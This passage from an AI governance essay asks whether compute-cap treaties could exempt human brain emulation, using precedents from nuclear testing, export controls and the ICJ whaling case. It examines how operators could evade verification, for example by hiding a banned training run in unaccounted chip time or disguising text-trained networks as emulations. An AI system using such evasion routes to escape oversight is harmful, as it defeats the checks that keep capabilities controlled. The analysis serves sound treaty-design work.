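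The Director-General may change the boundary of restricted research at once if delay would create a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council extends it. If the technical body then classified connectomics as prohibited, governments could not fund, teach or publish it, but if the body classified it as controlled, the work could continue under monitoring. In either case, the technical body might place American and Chinese auditors inside emulation laboratories, since the draft proposes this for projects that are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research".

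Article VIII would also affect emulation, because it restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. The draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, which probably covers neuromorphic chips. If human-scale emulation needs such chips, as some researchers think, the treaty would hold back their development. Even if emulation can use other chips, a project that takes decades would be limited to roughly those that existed when the treaty began.

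### How do other proposals and laws compare?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) treats emulation most strictly. It defines AI to include any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", which describes an emulation almost exactly. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. It would separately ban the development and use of human-level AI, defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A successful human emulation would meet that definition however little computing it used. The ban has no exception for research or medicine, although the treaty allows for lifting its computing limit if an international agency finds a safe way to build human-level AI.

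*A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and others, sets much higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban anything above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^19 FLOP/s of speed. An efficient emulation would run at a tenth of that speed limit, but its cluster could be rated at one to four times the limit, so its legality would depend on whether officials measured the speed of the program or the rated speed of the chips.

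*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s in its chapter *How to not build AGI*. The first limit applies to all the computing that goes into any output of an AI model. The essay's *Appendixes* count every digital calculation that could have changed the output, including those in data preparation and training.

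Under this method, an emulation with a memory would move closer to the limit the longer it ran. What an emulated person says today could depend on anything that has happened to the emulation since it began, so all the computing since then would count. A language model's total, by contrast, hardly grows with use, because the model usually starts each conversation from the same fixed parameters. The emulation would reach the limit after about 32 years at 10^18 FLOP/s, or a little over two years at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The years the original person spent in a body would add nothing, because only digital calculations count.

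Until then, a single emulation would fit within Aguirre's limits, but his other rules would still affect it. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep calculating. An emulated surgeon would combine high autonomy, generality and expert-level intelligence. AI with all three would need official approval before training and, before deployment, a safety case and a kill switch that nobody could remove.

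Aguirre would also hold developers strictly liable for any harm such a system did, even if they had taken proper care. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system used at most a tenth of the computing the caps allow. The efficient emulation might qualify at first, but the five-compartment version would be too fast to qualify.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop AI training by building limits into the hardware, so that chips cannot exceed a set number of operations or large clusters shut down automatically. But a simple counter would record an operation the same way whether it belonged to a language model, a brain emulation or a weather forecast. Unless the designers found a reliable way to recognise training, the device would also restrict emulation and ordinary simulation.

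The laws that governments have adopted are much milder. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not prohibit training them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties but no ban. The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so an emulation kept only for research would be exempt, but it would lose the exemption if its owner began to sell its work.

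| Text | Limit on total operations | Time for an emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s to perform that many | How it would treat a human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, banned above | 11.6 days | Fitting is caught, and learning probably is. A carve-out is possible |
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10^24, banned above | 11.6 days | Banned as human-level AI |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, banned above | 4 months | Caught if the chips count every operation |
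| Keep the Future Human | 10^27, banned above | 32 years | Covered as AI, but one emulation would start below the limit |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, reported above | 3 years | At most, its developer would have had to report it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, extra duties above | 4 months | Exempt if used only for research |

These thresholds are also likely to change, mostly downwards. In the 1990s the government raised its export thresholds because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The pressure on AI caps is downward, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, although their research restrictions are meant to slow this. Miotti expects his thresholds to fall over time, and Aguirre would let an international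 agency lower his.

The same reason would not reduce the computing that an emulation needs, which depends mainly on how much of the brain's biology the program has to copy. If Aguirre's speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s fell threefold every year, it would drop below the speed of the five-compartment emulation in about two years and below that of the efficient one in a little over four. An emulation that was lawful when the cap began could become unlawful without changing.

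## Which lessons carry over to an exemption for brain emulation?

An exemption needs a definition of what it permits, a unit of measurement, a limit in that unit, a way to revise the limit, checks on users, and an institution with a reason to defend the exemption. Stockpile stewardship and the supercomputer controls offer a lesson on each, but some depend on facts about bombs or 1990s servers that aren't true of brains.

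### What would the exemption permit?

Weapons simulation easily survived the test ban because the ban covered only explosions, so simulation needed no exemption that could later be withdrawn. The drafters of a compute cap could try the same approach by banning only AI training, but it would work only if brain emulation were as different from AI as simulating a nuclear explosion is from setting one off.

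Under the test ban, a government can permit every simulation without permitting an explosion, because a simulated explosion releases no energy. The same reasoning does not apply to brain emulation. A computer that accurately simulated a mathematician at work would prove theorems. More generally, an emulated mind would think and plan, and supporters of a halt want to keep machines from doing those things too well. An exemption for emulation could therefore produce what the halt is meant to prevent.

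Defenders of emulation can reply that the halt is aimed at superintelligence with goals that nobody chose, and that a faithful copy of one ordinary person, running at ordinary speed, would be about as dangerous as that person. But this reply depends on each of those qualifications. At a hundred times natural speed, the copy would do a year's thinking in under four days. Ten thousand copies would be a large research institute whose staff all had the same motives. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) points out that emulations would take far more computing to develop than to run, so their makers could produce them in bulk soon after the first one worked. An exemption should therefore limit the number of copies and their speed, and forbid changes that make the mind more capable.

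Bradley and Saad also use a story to show how a careless definition could fail. After AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban systems more advanced than the leading one of 2030. By 2080 a company can lawfully build an emulation called Emma, because she doesn't exceed the banned level on the law's benchmarks. Emma starts as an average of thousands of scanned brains and needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial-and-error adjustment before she can think coherently.

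A general exemption for "brain emulation" would probably cover Emma as well, although she isn't a copy of anyone. The main safety argument for emulation, that a copy of a trusted person would share that person's values, doesn't apply to her. The exemption should therefore cover only the emulation of one identified brain.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests how to word the rest. Its drafters had to ban poisons as weapons without banning their use in industry and medicine. According to the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The definition itself thus excludes permitted uses, and it does so by testing their purpose. The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A laboratory may keep a few grams of nerve agent to test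 gas masks, but several tonnes would be a chemical weapon whatever purpose the owner claimed.

An emulation exemption could use the same test by covering only a machine no larger than the declared brain requires. The test would be weaker for emulation, because even a legitimate emulation of a human brain needs a machine large enough for a forbidden training run, whereas testing gas masks doesn't take tonnes of nerve agent.

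### What should officials measure?

The export-control score of the 1990s largely left out memory and communication. H100-equivalents have the same weakness as a measure of compute for brain emulation, which needs memory above all and can't use most of the arithmetic included in an H100-equivalent.

Export officials wanted to know which computers were powerful so that they could refuse to license them. Officials running an emulation exemption would approve a powerful computer, and their main problem would then be finding out what it was doing, which even a better hardware score can't measure.

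They could measure the emulation in addition to the machine. One natural unit is the amount of brain activity simulated per second of real time. One emulated human brain running at normal speed would score 1, and ten copies at half speed would score 5. The 2024 Fudan simulation, if it had been a real emulation, would have scored 1/120. Bradley and Saad mention a 2021 simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum and covered only part of a brain, so it would have scored less than 1/600.

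A permission to run one human brain at natural speed would keep its meaning as chips and programs improved. If officials lowered the general cap because AI algorithms had become more efficient, they wouldn't have to change this permission.

The unit doesn't apply to other programs, however, since a language model doesn't simulate any seconds of brain activity. An operator could also call any network a brain and set its clock to give a low score. A licence would therefore also need to limit the machine, in both H100-equivalents and memory.

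### Can a limit separate emulation from AI training?

Goodman and colleagues thought an export threshold was worthwhile only if it was above the computing power that governments could no longer track and below what the feared uses required. Similarly, an exemption's limit must be high enough for the permitted use but too low for the forbidden one.

No such limit exists for human emulation. By the 2026 memo's figures, one emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, while 1,000 of them could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. Any machine that can run the emulation can also do the forbidden training, so the exemption has to depend on inspectors knowing which of the two is happening.

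A limit would still be useful for animal emulations. A worm or fly emulation needs no exemption, and a mouse emulation would only slightly exceed the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. If officials let mouse projects use 32, an owner who cheated could reach 10^24 FLOP in about one year instead of two. That extra risk is modest compared with the risk from a human-scale cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the same total in about 14 hours using 8-bit numbers.

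Officials could then raise the limit species by species, as projects showed results. They need not hurry to license a human-scale machine, because researchers can barely simulate the worm's nervous system, which has only 302 neurons. Bradley and Saad report that simulations of the whole system have only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours.

A machine with fixed hardware also becomes more dangerous as AI algorithms improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined a list of past AI innovations and counted how many of them could have been made under compute caps of various sizes. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow this progress dramatically. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall 243-fold in five years. The cluster of 20,000 could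 then train, in the same 14 hours, a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. The draft agreement restricts AI research partly to prevent this, but a licence for a human-scale machine shouldn't depend on those restrictions working.

### Who may change the terms, and when?

The export thresholds went out of date because officials had no effective duty to review them. Goodman and colleagues recommended a yearly review by a published method, and an emulation exemption could require one.

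But when officials were late to revise the export controls, the main harm was that exporters lost sales, and they complained until the government acted. If officials were late to tighten an AI cap, someone might train a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore extend the Director-General's thirty-day emergency powers to the training limits and the threshold for covered chip clusters. An emulation project, however, needs stable rules, because few investors would spend tens of billions of dollars on a project if one official could end its permission overnight.

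Drafters could meet both needs by separating suspension from revision. An official could suspend a project at once, but the suspension would end after thirty days unless the governing council confirmed it and gave reasons. The permanent terms would change only at scheduled reviews.

An exemption can also expire too early. The one in the 1992 law on nuclear testing expired before the laboratories had used it. The first human emulation is probably decades away, so an exemption for it could easily expire unused too.

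#### When would the cap itself end?

How long an exemption must last depends on how long the cap lasts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None of them set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

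Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a compute cap on four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition captures whether the danger has passed, and verifiability is how easily the parties can agree that it has been met. The other two are whether countries keep enough freedom to leave and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. The table gives his ratings for accuracy and verifiability and adds what each condition would mean for an emulation project.

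| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Consequence for emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The owner of an exempt cluster could prepare to switch to AI on that date |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Tells officials little about emulation, which doesn't exist yet |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Officials could adopt similar milestones for animal emulations |
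| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Emulation might compete with the project for chips |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | A country that left could use its exempt cluster at once |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. An agreement that lasted only five or seven years would end long before anyone could emulate a human, so the exemption would matter only if the parties kept renewing the cap. The exemption should therefore continue automatically with each renewal, or its supporters would have to win the same argument every few years.

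He would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the parties would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. An exempt emulation cluster would already be built, so an owner who expelled the inspectors could complete a 10^24 FLOP run on it within about a day.

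The agreement might also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while the world's computing power keeps growing. The more computing power there is, the sooner a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side has to respond. In the paper's worked example, cooperation can last 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if the two sides also carry out verified safety research on equal terms. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that 25.5 months to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring should help in general. By the same logic, an exempt cluster that is expensive to monitor would shorten the agreement, and the exemption would end with it.

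### How would inspectors know what the machine was doing?

The test ban offers little guidance on how to verify an exemption for brain emulation. Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion without any information about the laboratories' computers, so governments didn't need to monitor simulations. But emulation and AI training run on the same chips, so inspectors can't detect prohibited training without also examining permitted emulation.

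The supercomputer export controls are a closer precedent than the test moratorium, and their checks on how buyers used the machines mostly failed. India's weather computer was easier to supervise because it did one known job every day. The same lesson applies to brain emulation, so a cluster exempted for emulation should run only emulations.

Inspectors could now do more than their predecessors did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre would keep a register of what every chip did. Inspectors would check parts of the register by rerunning the declared programs, and the operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden training run.

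The operator of an emulation cluster would have to account for almost all of its computing. A cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, so leaving even 0.16% of a year's computing unaccounted for would be enough to hide one banned run.

Scher and Thiergart think this sort of verification would be difficult against a determined government. Rerunning programs requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and a skilled cheat could probably disguise a program's electricity use. They are more hopeful about fitting each chip with a tamper-resistant processor that could, for example, compare the chip's memory with the declared program. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

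#### Is it really an emulation?

Even if inspectors knew exactly which program had run, they would have to decide whether it was an emulation. Weapons scientists can compare their programs with records of 1,054 American tests, but nobody has emulated a human, so there is no successful emulation to compare a new one with. The imaging also destroys the brain, so researchers can't measure it again.

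The best substitute is to keep some of the evidence secret. Before the donor died, researchers would record far more brain activity than they needed to fit the model. Inspectors would keep part of the recordings secret and check whether the emulation could predict them. They would also compare the model's connections with the map of the donor's brain, because a network trained to imitate recordings might predict them well without working like the brain.

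They could also ask the emulation about its childhood and check the answers with the donor's family. This would be weaker evidence, because the operator might have given the answers to an ordinary language model.

#### Judging purpose without reading minds

The International Court of Justice had to judge Japan's claim that its whaling was for scientific research. The whaling convention lets any member government permit whaling "for purposes of scientific research" and set the number of whales and the conditions itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). Japan issued such permits for a large programme in the Antarctic. Australia sued in May 2010, and the court ruled against Japan in March 2014.

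According to the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), and the judgment itself, the court asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not try to define science. The judges accepted that the work was broadly scientific but found that the killing was not for purposes of research. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) lists what counted against Japan: it had barely justified its sample sizes, set no end date, produced few scientific results and cooperated little with other researchers.

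Inspectors could similarly ask an emulation team why it needs so many chips, when it will finish, what it has found, and whether other laboratories can check the results. They wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives, and a team that was really training AI would struggle to answer all of these questions convincingly.

Publishing results is risky for brain emulation in a way it wasn't for whales, because details of how a brain learns might help AI developers. A project might therefore have to report its results to the inspectors instead of publishing them.

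The court's ruling also came nearly four years after Australia sued, while a cheating operator might need less than a day. *Landmark Ruling on Whaling from the International Court of Justice* mentions early reports that Japan might only pause before launching a new research programme, and Japan did resume Antarctic research whaling in 2015. For emulation, someone other than the applicant's own government would have to apply the test before the machine was switched on.

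### Who would defend the exemption?

Weapons simulation lasted because powerful laboratories and the annual assessment of the arsenal depended on it, and because its failure might have meant a return to testing.

Emulation has no such laboratories, and no general would have to report that the country was less safe if a government closed a human emulation project. Bradley and Saad note that Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States have all supported large brain research projects, so some researchers might speak up for emulation. But many of them want to understand the brain or treat disease, and could do much of that work on small computers.

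Drafters could create some of the missing pressure by giving one office the job of promoting emulation and requiring it to report every year on what the cap was preventing. Governments would defend the exemption more strongly if they came to see emulation as a way to end the halt safely, because they would then need it as Congress needed stockpile stewardship. That depends on the science going well, and the 2026 memo puts the chance that emulation proves valuable at about 1%.

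A strong defender of an exemption can also be a problem. None of the weapons laboratories' plans specified a sufficient computing speed, and their machines kept growing. The office that promotes emulation should therefore have no say over the size of the machines and should not employ the inspectors.

The precedents offer no guidance on the interests of the emulated person. Bradley and Saad argue that common AI safety measures, such as confining an emulation, surveilling it or changing its goals, could seriously wrong it if it deserves moral consideration. Some of the checks above raise the same worry, since inspectors might copy a person's mind, rerun an hour of its life or switch it off for a month. A guardian could represent the person, but might become the exemption's most determined defender and make it harder to withdraw. Closing an emulation cluster might also end someone's life, unlike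 taking computing time away from a weapons laboratory.

### Would any exemption defeat the cap?

Some supporters of a cap want no exemptions at all. They have argued this against the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that would be exempt from the cap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) *new ai safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about a later treaty proposal, credits the consortium to Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis. People still propose projects of this kind. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, includes a plain-English draft treaty for one.

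The argument against an exemption depends on where the limit lies. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, every country will want to exceed it for its own important projects and will resent the one laboratory that is allowed to. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either, because nobody knows how to control the result, however good their intentions. People may accept a limit that nobody can exceed, even to cure cancer, but they are less likely to accept one that a more responsible group can exceed.

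Scher and colleagues partly answer this with supervised exemptions. They set their limit low because they don't know where the danger begins, so some runs above it will be harmless. Their technical body could approve a medical system, for example, unless the United States or China vetoed it, without giving one laboratory a general right to build what everyone else has given up.

This answer works well for a narrow medical system and badly for the consortium, whose purpose is to build what people fear. Emulation falls between the two. A mouse emulation is closer to the medical system, while a finished human emulation is closer to the consortium, especially if its owner can copy it or speed it up. The dilemma is therefore a good reason not to give human emulation a standing exemption, but a weaker objection to licences for single projects, each with its own limits.

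Licences still carry a political risk. If China gets one for a human emulation, the United States will probably want one too, and each could approve the other's in exchange for its own. The veto would then no longer protect anyone else.

### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration. No existing proposal contains it, and a real one would need much more detail.

> (1) The technical body may license a cluster above the cap to emulate the brain of one identified person or animal. The licensee must take the model's wiring from a map of that brain and fit the model to recordings from it. The technical body may approve other data to fill particular gaps. (2) The licensee may run one copy, no faster than the living brain, on a machine no larger than that copy requires. (3) The licensee may run nothing else on the machine and must account for all of the machine's computing time. Inspectors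 may read and rerun any program and test the model on recordings the licensee has not seen. (4) A licence lasts three years. The technical body must renew it if the licensee has kept the conditions and reported useful results. The Director-General may suspend the licence for up to thirty days, during which the licensee must preserve the emulation's state. (5) An independent guardian represents the emulated person in every decision under this clause.

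#### A declared emulation

Suppose a university applies to use 20,000 H100-equivalents to emulate one donor who consented before she died. It has a complete map of her brain and several years of recordings. The machine is within the memo's range, so the technical body could grant a licence under the clause.

The main difficulty is that no recording will be detailed enough to determine the strength of each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. The university would have to fill the gaps with typical values from other brains or with a trained model's guesses. If the technical body forbade this, the clause would probably rule out every early emulation. If it allowed too much filling in, the result would be closer to Emma than to the donor.

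The emulation would also become harder for inspectors to check as it aged. Their secret recordings show the donor's brain as it was before she died. After ten years of new experiences, the emulation should respond differently from the recordings, and inspectors might not be able to tell whether it had learned something or the university had altered it.

The promise of renewal also conflicts with the draft agreement, because either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decision. The clause would protect a long project only if both countries gave up their veto over renewals, and they might well refuse.

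#### A weapons machine that trains AI

If the owners of a machine like El Capitan switched from simulating warheads to training a language model, the clause wouldn't protect them, because they wouldn't be emulating a brain. The ordinary ban would apply, and the training run would violate it after about 13 hours at half the machine's 16-bit peak speed.

They couldn't easily use an emulation licence as cover either, because they would have to move all their weapons work to another machine and let foreign inspectors read every program on the licensed one.

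But the clause doesn't help inspectors catch them. Under the draft agreement, sensitive military sites could receive lighter checks. If inspectors checked the machine's work only once a month, it could perform nearly 6 × 10^25 operations between visits, almost sixty times the limit for one training run. The emulation project would face much stricter checks than a military machine at least as capable of training AI. Fixing this would require the parties to apply the same accounting rules to weapons computers, and the computers' owners would strongly resist that.

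#### A "brain-inspired" network

Suppose a company trains a large network on text, arranges its parts roughly like the regions of a brain, and calls it an emulation. The clause easily excludes this network, because the company can't name any person whose brain it copied and has no brain map to compare with the network, and the network would fail the test on unseen recordings.

A cleverer company might start with a real map of a donor's brain, train the network on enormous amounts of text, and describe this as letting the emulation read. The speed limit would help prevent this, because a person who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through only about 105 million words a year. Language models train on trillions of words, and reading a single trillion at that speed would take about 9,500 years.

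The company would therefore do its text training earlier, while it was fitting the model. The speed limit can't reasonably apply at that stage, because fitting any emulation may require researchers to run it many times, much faster than real time. The clause does restrict the data, and inspectors would notice a large amount of text among the brain recordings. But the company could ask to use a pretrained network to fill gaps in its measurements, just as the honest university might. Because the clause sets no threshold, the technical body would have to decide how much of a mind can come from general training before the mind is no longer a copy of someone's.
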